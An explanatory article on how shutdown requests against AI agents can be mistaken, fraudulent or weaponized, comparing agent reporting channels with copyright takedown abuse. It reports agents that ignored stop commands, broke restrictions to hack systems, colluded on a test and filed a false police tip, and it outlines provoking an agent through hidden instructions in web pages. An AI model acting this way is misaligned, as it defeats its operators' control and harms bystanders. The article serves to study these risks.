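# Fraudulent and weaponized shutdown requests against legitimate AI agents

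## How AI agents are reported and shut down

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions on someone's behalf, such as browsing websites, sending messages, running code or spending money. A shutdown request is a report that asks the recipient to stop or restrict an agent. These requests come from people an agent has harmed, officials, companies that find an agent probing their systems and, since September 2026, other agents. A competitor, harasser or censor can also send one to disable an agent that has done nothing wrong. The recipient may have little more than a few lines of text to tell these senders apart.

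Quillcart is an imaginary small company with a shopping agent. A customer types in a list, and the agent compares prices across online shops and orders from the cheapest. A large retailer keeps losing sales to the shops the agent picks, and its managers want the agent shut down.

Quillcart is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and answers for it. The agent calls an AI model that Quillcart did not build and that another company, the vendor, hosts. The vendor holds Quillcart's account records and can close the account. Each customer's order runs in a separate copy of the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call such a copy an agent instance, meaning the model and its supporting software as they run for one user, with their own interaction history, tools and memory. They compare it to a running process on a computer and point out that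 two instances of the same agent can behave differently and so may deserve different treatment. If one instance places forty orders that nobody wanted, a complaint about "the Quillcart agent" does not specify whether the fault lies in that instance or in the whole product.

### Halt points

A halt is any measure that stops or restricts an agent, and several parties can impose one. They control different things, and how much activity a halt stops depends greatly on who imposes it.

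| Halt point | Who controls it | What stops in the Quillcart case |
|---|---|---|
| A stop command to the agent | The customer or Quillcart | One order, or one instance |
| The agent's credentials, such as passwords, access tokens and payment permissions | Whoever issued them: a shop, a bank, an email provider, the customer | Only the actions that need that credential |
| The operator's vendor account | The vendor | Every instance that calls that vendor's models |
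| Hosting or domain name | The hosting company, or the registrar that manages the name | Quillcart's servers or website, and whatever else depends on them |
| Marketplace listing | The app store or agent marketplace | New installations, and sometimes existing ones |
| A block by the affected site | The shop that the agent visits | Visits to that one shop |

The gentlest measures depend most on the agent's cooperation. The *AI agent system developers* page of the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, describes an OpenClaw agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, despite stop commands. It also describes a personal assistant that reportedly summarised retained emails after its user had disconnected its access to Google. Each entry rests on only one or two reports, but together they illustrate the limits of the measures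 in the first two rows of the table. An agent may carry on after a command, and withdrawing a credential does not remove data already copied. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 addresses this by placing the controller outside the system. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the controller under this standard need not be a person, since people often cannot observe or interpret an AI system's internal changes in time to intervene.

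The rival retailer can take the action in the last row, blocking Quillcart's agent from its own site, without anyone's permission, and nobody else loses anything. But the agent would still send shoppers elsewhere, so this does not solve the retailer's commercial problem. To stop the agent everywhere, the retailer has to persuade the vendor, the host or a marketplace, which know neither party well and cannot directly see what happened. The vendor cannot stop the agent if Quillcart runs an openly available model on its own machines.

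### Pressure for faster shutdown in 2026

In the summer of 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected several days of data theft and other unauthorised activity and alerted the FBI. The intruders were AI agents, according to PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026). In *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Brangham and Norris report that hundreds of OpenAI agents broke their restrictions and hacked into another company, and mention similar events at Anthropic and Meta. In early September Reuters documented thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, using an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers soon found more such gathering places, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

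Demands for testimony and stricter oversight quickly followed in the US Congress, according to *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

Smaller cases better show why people with no connection to an agent need a way to report it. The AI Incident Database also lists an agent that reportedly exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. That member could not command the agent or revoke its credentials. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is a first-hand account of an agent that published a personal attack on the blog's author, who concluded that such harassment now takes little effort to produce and is hard to trace. The operator eventually came forward, but a victim cannot count on that.

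Outsiders also cannot rely on the companies involved to disclose incidents promptly. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* cites a count by the security company Manifold Security of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to a disclosure was 70 days, and only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. The true delay is probably longer, since the count leaves out incidents that nobody disclosed. Manifold sells AI security, so its framing calls for some care, but the dates are easy to check.

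### Reporting channels in late 2026

Most of the channels that can actually halt an agent existed before agents did. Hosting companies and domain registrars have long run abuse desks that accept reports from anyone. A typical form has fields for the address of the offending site, a category such as phishing or malware, and supporting evidence such as logs or message headers. The staff can suspend a server, an account or a domain name. A victim who knows only that "a shopping agent" did something has trouble providing the address.

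AI vendors can close an operator's account, but many of their reporting forms serve other purposes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found them hard to discover and inconsistent with one another. OpenAI's content form, for users and developers who encounter output that breaks its policies, has between six and nine required fields. Its security form, hosted by the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, has four. Anthropic's security form, managed by HackerOne, another bug-bounty company, has five and is one of only three in the survey that allow anonymous reports. Both security forms are meant for vulnerabilities in the vendor's own systems. A complaint that a customer is running a harmful agent fits awkwardly, even though the vendor is best placed to act on it. OpenAI also has an AI phone assistant for general questions, but it cannot submit a report or start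 an account review.

The mismatch comes from the conventions of computer security. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a security report traditionally involves an attacker, a vulnerable system and an operator who is the victim. In the cases of the gym member and the blogger, the operator's own agent causes the harm and the victim is a bystander.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built in response to their survey, comes closer to a general channel. Anyone may use it to report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could exploit the flaw, and whether the matter involves child sexual abuse material, which the system sends elsewhere. They then complete six required fields, with up to thirty fields in all. Logs, reproduction steps and session identifiers are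 optional, so a report can be supported only by a description. Contact details are also optional, although the core fields listed for the machine-readable version include a reporter identifier. Reporters can download the report or send it to developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, as a demo that delivers to only a few organisations. FLARE-AI routes reports, and the recipients decide whether to halt a system.

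Two hotlines for agents appeared in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, runs one of them, the AI Contact Hotline. It suits agents in closed test environments that can fetch web pages but cannot send data. The agent writes its report into the web address it requests, and the server reads it there. Greenblatt's instruction is "Don't use this if you aren't an AI." Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* reports that people can file by hand on both hotlines, but Greenblatt's wording is the better guide to who should use his. The rule is hard to enforce because nothing in a plain web request proves whether a person or a program wrote it.

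The other service, the AI Agent Hotline (agenthotline.ai), is for agents with full internet access. Diario Popular describes a single command that submits a report without a browser or an email account, and an option to make the report public. People can also file reports there. Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* adds that the site has instructions developers can copy into their own agents that tell the agents to immediately report credible signs of unauthorised access, security breaches or misuse of logins. Heute counted three calls from agents, two of them about the Hugging Face incident, but did not make clear which hotline took them. Three calls are too few to show how either service handles bad reports. As the press describes them, neither hotline requires evidence, and both pass information to people instead of stopping anything themselves.

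The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, is still a proposal. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) attributes the draft to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them. The draft invites model deployers, AI developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. The duties Axios describes would do little directly for the gym member, but they could matter in a dispute over Quillcart, because the best evidence of what an agent did is usually in the operator's logs, which an outside reporter never sees.

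Similarly, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as its starting date, but the main high-risk requirements now apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duty falls on the provider, and the article doesn't give injured bystanders a way to report incidents themselves.

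Chan and colleagues treat incident reporting as part of a larger set of shared systems around agents. In their scheme, people can file reports, and so can agents that deal with other agents. They group reporting with rollbacks, which are tools that undo an agent's actions. Reporting also complements oversight layers, which let a user or other party intervene before an action takes effect. Reversing forty bad orders after a report may help the victim more than closing Quillcart's account. Oversight layers and rollbacks help even when few companies adopt them, whereas an agent identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it.

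An open channel needs some way to filter out spurious reports. Chan and colleagues warn that anonymity allows Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, and they propose binding an agent to a legal identity that need not be public. If agents that file reports were bound this way, a channel could trace a flood of complaints to one source while keeping the source's name confidential. Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that near-identical reports with slightly different wording could overwhelm the system, and suggested software that compares meaning instead of exact text. Such software removes repetition but does not establish whether the remaining report is true, and two honest victims of the same agent may well write similar reports.

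Commentators on the hotlines saw the risk at once. Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* urged verification before anyone relies on a report, since an agent can make mistakes and someone can manipulate what it sends. *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations*, on a French site for software developers, described a malicious agent flooding a hotline with false reports to paralyse legitimate systems. Those reports would have an effect only if somebody with control of a halt point acted on them, but that could easily happen. FLARE-AI's design allows one submission to reach a vendor, a security coordinator and an incident database together, and a vendor that later finds the claim in the database could easily mistake the copy for independent confirmation. Longpre and colleagues themselves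 acknowledge that dissemination could be abused without proper access controls.

### Two errors and three kinds of bad report

A recipient who can halt an agent can err by leaving a harmful one running or by stopping a legitimate one. Either error mostly harms other people. In a case like Hugging Face's, delay gives the intruder more time inside the system. If the vendor wrongly closes Quillcart's account, customers lose half-finished orders and Quillcart loses its business, while the vendor loses the fees of one small client. After the headlines of 2026, a vendor probably has more to fear from leaving a harmful agent running than from stopping a legitimate one.

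If a recipient requires less proof, fewer harmful agents escape but more innocent ones are stopped, and requiring more proof does the opposite. Only better evidence reduces both errors. Longpre and colleagues chose broad intake for FLARE-AI partly to miss fewer real problems, which is sensible for a system that only collects and forwards reports. If a channel that closes accounts automatically accepted reports as broadly, the rival retailer could easily get a legitimate agent shut down.

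A **mistaken** report is false but honest. For example, a shopkeeper might see forty orders cancelled within an hour and blame Quillcart's agent when a customer's own script was responsible. A **fraudulent** report includes something the reporter knows is false, such as server logs that a retailer's staff have doctored to show the agent guessing passwords. A **weaponized** report is meant to disable its target, and it may be accurate. If Quillcart's agent has ignored a retailer's terms of use, which forbid automated visits, the retailer might report the violation to the vendor, the host and the marketplace on the eve of a big sale.

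These categories overlap, and the doctored logs are both fraudulent and weaponized. Someone whom an agent really did harm may invent a detail to get attention, which makes the report fraudulent even though the person has no wish to harm an innocent party. Checking the facts can expose the shopkeeper's mistake and the doctored logs, but it cannot settle what to do about the accurate report on the eve of the sale. In that case, the recipient must decide whether a breach of one shop's terms justifies stopping the agent everywhere.

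### Takedown notices in US and EU law

The best-developed legal procedures for disputes over shutdown requests concern online material, but they can affect an agent indirectly through its website, code or marketplace listing.

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a hosting service from damages for its users' copyright infringement if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. The notice must identify the work and the material, give contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. The host does not have to investigate whether the material infringes. The user can reply with a counter-notice, after which the host puts the material back in 10 to 14 business days unless the sender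 goes to court. A sender who knowingly and materially misrepresents that material is infringing is liable for the resulting damages.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers all illegal content, and anyone may send a host a notice about it. The notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and include a statement of good faith. It should also include the sender's name and email address, unless it concerns child sexual abuse offences. The host must decide diligently and objectively, and must give the affected user reasons for a restriction. Online platforms above a certain size must also run an internal complaints system and, for a reasonable period, stop handling notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

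## How shutdown requests are abused

Takedown procedures rely heavily on the honesty of the people who use them, so a false notice that contains every required statement often works as well as a true one. Competitors, impersonators and political operatives have all exploited this. Error-prone software has caused similar damage, apparently without malice. The known cases concern websites, shops and social media accounts. As of early December 2026, there was no public case of a fraudulent outside complaint stopping a deployed AI agent, so the risk to agents is inferred from how reporting channels work.

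### False claims by competitors

In November 2023, Google sued two people in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, who appeared to have ties to websites selling printed T-shirts. According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), they used at least 65 Google accounts to send thousands of false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses belonging to other online shops. Google suspected that notices against another half a million addresses were also false.

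Google's web form asked for a name, an email address, a country, a link to the original work and the web addresses to remove. Senders ticked boxes to make the declarations the DMCA requires and typed a signature. The form rejected a signature that didn't match the name given, but this didn't prevent the use of a false name. The defendants claimed to represent Amazon in a complaint about a shirt with a joke about a Beyoncé song, and Elon Musk in one about a shirt for pharmacy technicians. They sometimes entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name. Anyone who read these notices carefully would probably have rejected them. Google used staff and software to review requests, but it received requests against more than 600 million web addresses a year, and a notice with all the legally required elements was likely to succeed.

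The shops stayed online, but their pages disappeared from Google's search results. In the worst case, the defendants targeted more than 35,000 web addresses of a single large retailer between August and December 2022. Google put the revenue lost by the retailer and its sellers at over $5 million, and its own loss at $2 million to $3 million. Google wrote in *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* that the scheme had removed the websites of over 100,000 businesses. That overstates the allegation, because the court filing counts individual web addresses, almost a third of which belonged to one retailer.

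Neither defendant responded to the suit. On 27 September, the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Google a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024). The court permanently barred the two from sending Google notices based on false claims of ownership, opening Google accounts, and using Google's products to promote their sites or harm anyone else. Google had at first asked for damages as well but ultimately sought only the injunction, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*.

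Since the defendants never appeared, nobody tested Google's evidence in court. The order is also hard to enforce against people abroad who used invented names, because Google must first recognise them when they return. Search Engine Roundtable's *DMCA Takedowns Causing Havoc In Google Search* (2026) reports that the problem has grown since the suit and that some companies now blackmail sites with fake notices. This is the impression of a trade journalist who sees complaints daily, not a measurement.

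The retailer that wants Quillcart's agent gone could copy most of this. Its managers could open a few dozen email accounts, pose as small shops, and tell the vendor that the agent had guessed passwords on their sites. A reviewer can spot a false copyright notice by opening the links and comparing the original work with the alleged copy. A complaint about an agent's behaviour is harder to check because the alleged visit is over, and the retailer can invent server logs if the vendor asks for them.

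Google removed pages address by address, but a vendor that believes the complaints may well close the whole account. PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* describes one such case. The seller, who blames a competitor for the original counterfeit complaint, sent Amazon his invoices and got the product listing back. Three days later, Amazon suspended his entire selling account over the same allegation. He uploaded the invoices again and Amazon emailed to clear the product for sale, but the account stayed closed. This is only the seller's side of the dispute, but the sequence is plausible if separate teams or systems handle listings and accounts.

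### Impersonating rights holders and officials

The T-shirt sellers used Amazon's name to claim a right they did not have. An official's name adds the threat of prosecution.

In February 2019 Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, received a complaint in the name of the New Jersey Attorney General's office about files for 3D-printed guns. The sender demanded that they be deleted within 24 hours and threatened criminal charges. Cloudflare did not host the files, so it passed the complaint on, as it does with most complaints about content, and took no other action. The website's operator and several other parties then sued New Jersey.

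Cloudflare's *The Curious Case of the Garden State Imposter* (2019) describes how the lawsuit prompted the company to re-examine the complaint. The sender had used the general abuse form, although police and prosecutors normally write to a dedicated address. The complaint had come from an IP address in Slovakia. The contact email belonged to the state but was a public address for crime tips. The Attorney General's office eventually told the court that the complaint was fake, and Cloudflare found a pattern of other fake reports from the same IP address.

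All of these clues were available on the first day, but nobody checked them until the dispute had reached a court. By then, Cloudflare had forwarded the fake complaint to people who took it seriously enough to sue the wrong party. The complaint did no worse damage because Cloudflare would not act on a legal threat alone, whereas a nervous host with a 24-hour deadline might have deleted the files.

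OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked the model to polish internal status reports. One report quoted a security official who said that operators had forged documents from a US county court and presented them to a social media platform to trigger a takedown. The official said they had not carried the attempt through but that it showed potential.

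An attacker targeting Quillcart could write to the vendor, posing as a national cybersecurity agency, and claim that the shopping agent belonged to a group of escaped agents and had to stop within the hour. Before the summer of 2026, a vendor might have dismissed this claim as absurd. The attacker could also pose as Quillcart's founder and ask the vendor to cancel the agent's access keys, without accusing the agent of anything.

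### Coordinated reporting and takedowns for hire

Many platforms treat the number of reports as a sign of how serious a problem is, so anyone with enough accounts can make a false complaint look serious.

OpenAI encountered an early attempt to use AI for this purpose in 2024. It banned a small number of accounts, operating mainly in Vietnamese, that had generated short comments suited to reporting posts by independent Vietnamese media on Facebook and YouTube. According to OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024), the users supplied only the titles and descriptions of videos, so the comments were generic and asserted that a video broke the rules without giving evidence. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had filed the reports. The posts it identified were still online, and it gave the operation the lowest score on its scale of impact. The case therefore shows intent and a method that takes little effort,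 but no success. A reviewer who wanted to know which rule a video broke, and at which moment, would have found neither in these comments, but a system that only counted reports would have missed the omission.

The operation OpenAI described in 2026 was far larger. The banned user's status reports mentioned about 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics. The operators claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts to target one pro-Taiwan account on X with hostile comments and false reports. The user also suggested that some false reports had included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence.

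Operators described a subtler method against Hui Bo, a Chinese dissident. They said they posted abusive replies to Hui's posts, provoked Hui into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports against Hui's answers. They told their superiors that X had restricted the account as a result. OpenAI found that X had restricted it by 29 November 2025, but could not confirm that anyone had sent the reports or that they caused the restriction. The operators also had a reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

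Provocation would probably work better against an agent than against a person. The retailer could hide instructions in its product pages, or give the agent contradictory orders, until it did something foolish such as buying forty kettles. The retailer would then send the vendor an accurate record of the purchase. The record would confirm the complaint, so the vendor would need to see the earlier exchanges to learn who had caused the behaviour. A related trick, framing, makes harmful conduct appear to come from an innocent party. In 2024 someone framed relays of the anonymity network Tor by forging their addresses on hostile traffic. Provocation differs because Quillcart's agent would actually have bought the kettles.

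Counting rules have already been applied to add-ons for AI agents. OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run themselves, has a marketplace called ClawHub for add-ons known as "skills". OpenClaw Lab, an unofficial site, carries what appears to be an earlier version of ClawHub's documentation. Under those rules, ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three unique reports, and each signed-in user could have up to 20 active reports. Four accounts were therefore enough to hide a skill. Someone with 65 accounts, the number in Google's lawsuit, could have hidden 325 skills at once with 1,300 active reports.

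The current rules in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* do not mention this threshold. They allow holds on severe findings, which moderators can lift if they confirm a false positive, and people who abuse reporting can face action against their accounts. Copyright complaints go through a separate form that needs no sign-in, but OpenClaw staff review each one by hand, which makes the open form much less dangerous.

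Attackers may not even need their own accounts. On 13 April 2026 somebody using the name "clean_search" advertised a takedown service on a cybercrime forum, according to BforeAI's *Abuse-Management-as-a-Service*. The seller claimed to process more than 15,000 abuse requests a day. Prices ran from about $100 for a mass submission of phishing reports to $1,000 for an expedited "hold", which stops a domain name from working, at certain registrars. The seller also offered to remove holds, and so could in principle earn money from both attacker and victim.

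BforeAI sells protection against malicious domains, so it has an interest in alarming its readers. It acknowledges that it would be difficult to confirm whether the service works, and a seller on a crime forum may be lying. Regardless, as BforeAI points out, a site can lose visitors while a registrar reviews a complaint, so the attacker may benefit even if the registrar eventually dismisses it. Large volumes of false reports also slow the handling of true ones.

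The rival retailer can easily afford $100. The advertised service covers domain names, search results and hosting, so it could be used against Quillcart's website but not its vendor account. If vendors start to act on outside complaints as readily as registrars do, sellers of such services will presumably offer to target vendor accounts too.

### Copyright notices against journalism

One of the best-documented cases involves Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism. In early 2026 it published an investigation of Clickout Media, a marketing company that had bought news websites and used their reputation with Google to promote online casinos. In March a copyright notice removed the article from Google's search results. The sender claimed that it copied an unrelated 2024 piece on the technology site The Verge. The removal also included another trade publication's follow-up,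 according to Search Engine Journal's *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google*.

The same thing happened in June to a second Press Gazette article, which described how Clickout Media had bought three sports news sites and introduced AI-generated reporters whose stories contained many errors. An entity called DRF Corp complained that Press Gazette had copied its content "word for word, including all images". The alleged original was a month-old Reddit post about casinos, which had since been deleted.

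*US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that both articles returned after some days and that Google had not notified the publisher of either removal. Google reinstated the first one quickly after Press Gazette asked for comment. Few website owners have a journalist to make that request for them. Nobody has publicly identified the senders. Clickout Media had an obvious interest in both removals, but that does not prove it sent the notices.

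In both cases the supposed original was older than the article, so comparing dates would not have raised suspicion. Catching the fraud required comparing the texts or noticing that the second "original" no longer existed. Google has acknowledged in its Transparency Report that it cannot always verify requests or warn a site's owner before removal. Reading two pages would take a minute, but Google handles hundreds of millions of addresses a year, and the law gives it little reason to check each one. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) blames the design of the DMCA, which favors speed over accuracy.

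Publishers without Press Gazette's contacts may wait much longer. Helsinki Times (2026) complained in October that false notices had kept some of its consumer guides and specialised reporting out of Google's results for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue, though this is the newspaper's own account.

An agent that gathers or publishes information would be vulnerable in the same way. If Quillcart's agent published a weekly comparison showing that the retailer raised its prices just before each sale, the retailer could claim copyright in the product photographs and get the comparison removed from search results. It could also tell the vendor that the agent was scraping its site without permission. That complaint would do more harm, because it could stop the agent from collecting new prices as well as hide those already published. It might also be accurate, like the terms-of-use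 report on the eve of the sale.

### The itch.io outage

In December 2024 itch.io, a marketplace for independent video games, went offline for several hours after BrandShield, a company that uses AI to find misuse of its clients' brands, reported a page on the site. According to itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, a user had made the page as a fan page for *Funko Fusion*, a game based on the toy company Funko's figurines, and included screenshots and links to the official site.

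The parties disagree about what happened next. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) quotes Corcoran as saying that BrandShield sent separate reports of "fraud and phishing" to itch.io's hosting company, Linode, and its domain registrar, iwantmyname. Corcoran removed the page, disabled the user's account and told both companies. Linode closed the case, but iwantmyname never replied. Five or six days after the reports arrived, the registrar's control panel showed that the domain was on hold. Corcoran suspected that nobody had closed the ticket and that an automatic system had then disabled the domain. Corcoran still considered BrandShield the malicious actor, believing it had alleged phishing to get a faster response than a copyright or trademark complaint would.

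Funko replied that one of its brand protection partners had found a page imitating the game's development website. It said the request covered only that page and that it had never sought the removal of itch.io. BrandShield also said it had asked for the removal of one address and that the service providers had decided to take down the whole site.

A representative of the registrar, iwantmyname, told the gaming publication Polygon that it had reinstated the domain "after the registrant finally responded to our notice and took appropriate action". Game World Observer also reported the statement. Corcoran, however, claimed to have responded days earlier. PC Gamer's *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down by Funko* quotes an itch.io post saying that nobody had read its confirmation. Both accounts could be accurate if the message arrived but no one at the registrar opened it, though only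 the registrar's records could show whether this happened.

BrandShield is right that somebody else switched off the site, but this defence is weaker than it sounds because a registrar cannot remove a single page. It can only ask its customer to remove the page or disable the whole domain. Anyone who reports one page to a registrar, especially for phishing, should expect it to disable the domain if the request to the customer fails. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* points out that neither company's statement explained why the report alleged fraud and phishing, neither of which seemed to fit the page. The registrar had the last opportunity to prevent the outage, and by Corcoran's account the offending page had already been gone for days.

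There is no good evidence that anyone intended to take itch.io offline. The site went down because the report was filed under the wrong category, the reply went unread, and an expired timer was probably counted as a refusal. The same ordinary failures could close Quillcart's account. Brand-protection software might detect the retailer's logo in the agent's order summaries and report the agent to the vendor for phishing. Quillcart could remove the logo that afternoon, answer the vendor, and still lose its account the following week because the ticket was still open.

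Agents could also file careless reports. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website during automated testing. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly bar it from filling in forms. Police said that their system had flagged the July message as spam and that it never reached investigators. A hotline for agents could not easily rely on the same kind of spam filter, since every report it receives looks automated.

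### How agents compare with web pages as targets

Halting an agent generally does more damage than hiding a page, mainly because the agent may be in the middle of a task. When Google restored Press Gazette's articles, they were unchanged. If a vendor stops Quillcart's agent for two days, orders will be left half-finished, discounts will have expired and shop logins may have lapsed, and restoring the account repairs none of this. An attacker who understands the work can choose the worst moment, such as the evening before a holiday, when a short halt would be enough to do the damage.

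Depending on one vendor account widens the damage. In February 2026 Google restricted or suspended paying users who had connected its Gemini models to OpenClaw, citing malicious use and strain on the service. The OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026), another of its AI-generated entries, reports that some of them also lost access to other parts of their Google accounts. Some users say Google suspended them by mistake. On a Google forum, vrbarros, in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, reported a suspension after a few hours of use without OpenClaw or any bot, and blamed a browser extension that tracked usage limits. A reply on the forum mentioned a system-wide automated reversal of suspensions. No outside complaint was involved, but a false report that persuaded a vendor to suspend an account in this way could cut off the same range of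 services.

If an attacker gets one instance of an agent stopped, the others carry on, so the halt achieves little for the retailer. But an agent that handles thousands of orders a day will occasionally get one wrong, and an attacker who places enough orders can collect genuine errors instead of inventing them. A website with a few hundred fixed pages gives an attacker far fewer errors to collect.

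In other respects, agents are harder to attack than websites. Anyone can look up a website's registrar, but Quillcart's customers may not know which vendor's model its agent calls. The retailer would have to find out or report the agent to several vendors. Quillcart can also move to another vendor or to its own machines, which is usually easier than replacing a well-known domain name, although the switch takes time and may change how the agent behaves.

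The DMCA's protection from damages gives a host a strong reason to remove material before checking the claim, but it does not cover a vendor that closes an account over alleged bad behaviour. A copyright notice can still target the agent's website, code or marketplace listing. The retailer would probably start there, because the notice has a familiar form and its recipient has a legal reason to comply.

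The closest public case to a wrongly halted agent is that of Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina and gave an AI assistant called Baby Mia access to his company's Facebook pages. The assistant ran on Meta's own Muse platform, but Meta's moderation systems reportedly mistook its activity for a hacker's and suspended the pages for about a week. No outsider had reported the agent. Thomas is suing for $75,000 and says he lost at least $25,000 in work, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000*. He regained access after a senator's office became involved. No court has ruled on his claim. If a platform's own software can mistake legitimate automation for an intrusion, a false report of an intrusion would likely be believed.

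The absence of a known case may partly reflect how little information is public. Press Gazette could read the notices against it because Google sends copies to Lumen, a public database of takedown requests. AI vendors do not appear to publish complaints about their customers' agents in any comparable form. If a vendor closes an operator's account for "abuse", the operator may never learn that anyone complained, or who did.

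## How often takedown channels receive false requests and act on them

No complaints about AI agents have been published, so any estimate of how many are false has to come from other takedown channels. The most data is available on copyright takedowns. Researchers have read samples of real notices and sent false ones to see who complies. Several platforms also publish the share of notices they reject.

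### Audits of real notices

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) randomly sampled 1,826 of the more than 108 million removal requests that the Lumen database received over six months in 2013. They checked each request for defects and, where they could, compared the targeted page with the work it supposedly copied. In 4.2% of cases, the page plainly did not match the work. Altogether, 28.4% of the requests had some feature that put their validity in doubt. Besides mismatches, these features included bad formatting, complaints about matters outside copyright, and possible fair use, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*.

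A questionable request may still be correct, since a badly formatted notice can concern a pirated film. The 4.2% figure is closer to a rate of false claims, and careless matching software probably caused most of those. The audit could not measure intent.

The researchers also examined requests to Google Image Search, where individuals and small businesses send more of the notices. About 70% of these requests raised serious questions, but one person had sent more than half of all the requests, and without that person the figure fell to a little over a third. According to Copyright Evidence's summary, *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, automated notices mostly had trouble identifying the work, while small senders mostly had weak claims. Monitoring software that mistakes another company's bot for Quillcart would be making the first kind of error, and a shopkeeper who reports Quillcart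 because he believes that comparing prices is illegal would be making the second.

Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were worse on average, but that automation had increased the volume until meaningful human review became difficult or impossible.

The 28% defect rate applies only to notices Google received in 2013, though many news reports presented it as the rate for all piracy notices. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* correctly objected that the sample came from Lumen, whose notices mostly went to Google. Google also funded the study and benefits from evidence that notices are unreliable, which is a reason for some care. Later audits exist, but the newest accuracy study listed by CREATe, a copyright research centre, dates from 2021, before AI writing tools were in general use.

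### YouTube's public form and restricted tools

YouTube is a useful comparison because it has several channels for the same kind of complaint. Anyone can use its public web form, but it limits access to its other removal tools. The most restricted is Content ID, which scans uploads for matches with files that rights holders have supplied. YouTube counts a request as abusive if its reviewers think the sender deliberately made a likely false claim of ownership. It counts a request as invalid if the sender misunderstood the law or left out necessary information, which roughly corresponds to a mistaken report. The table covers videos that people asked YouTube to remove between July and December 2023.

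| Tool | Removed | Invalid | Abusive | Removals that uploaders contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 86.30% | 6.48% | 6.17% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 94.93% | 4.04% | 0.96% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 98.60% | 1.34% | 0.00% | 1.5% |

The pattern was the same in 2025. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that YouTube judged more than 6% of web form requests abusive, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. The share of web form requests judged abusive barely changed between the two reports, although AI writing tools improved greatly. Reviewers may have missed better-written false claims.

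YouTube describes four common types of abuser: impersonators, competitors, people trying to remove criticism, and "backdaters", who pretend to have made a work first. Access limits keep out impersonators, but a trusted sender's mistake can spread much further. A news channel once gave Content ID some public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA.

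In 2025 Content ID made about 2.5 billion claims. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of them and won 67.42% of those disputes. The low dispute rate is a poor measure of how many claims were wrong, although YouTube treats it as a sign that the system works.

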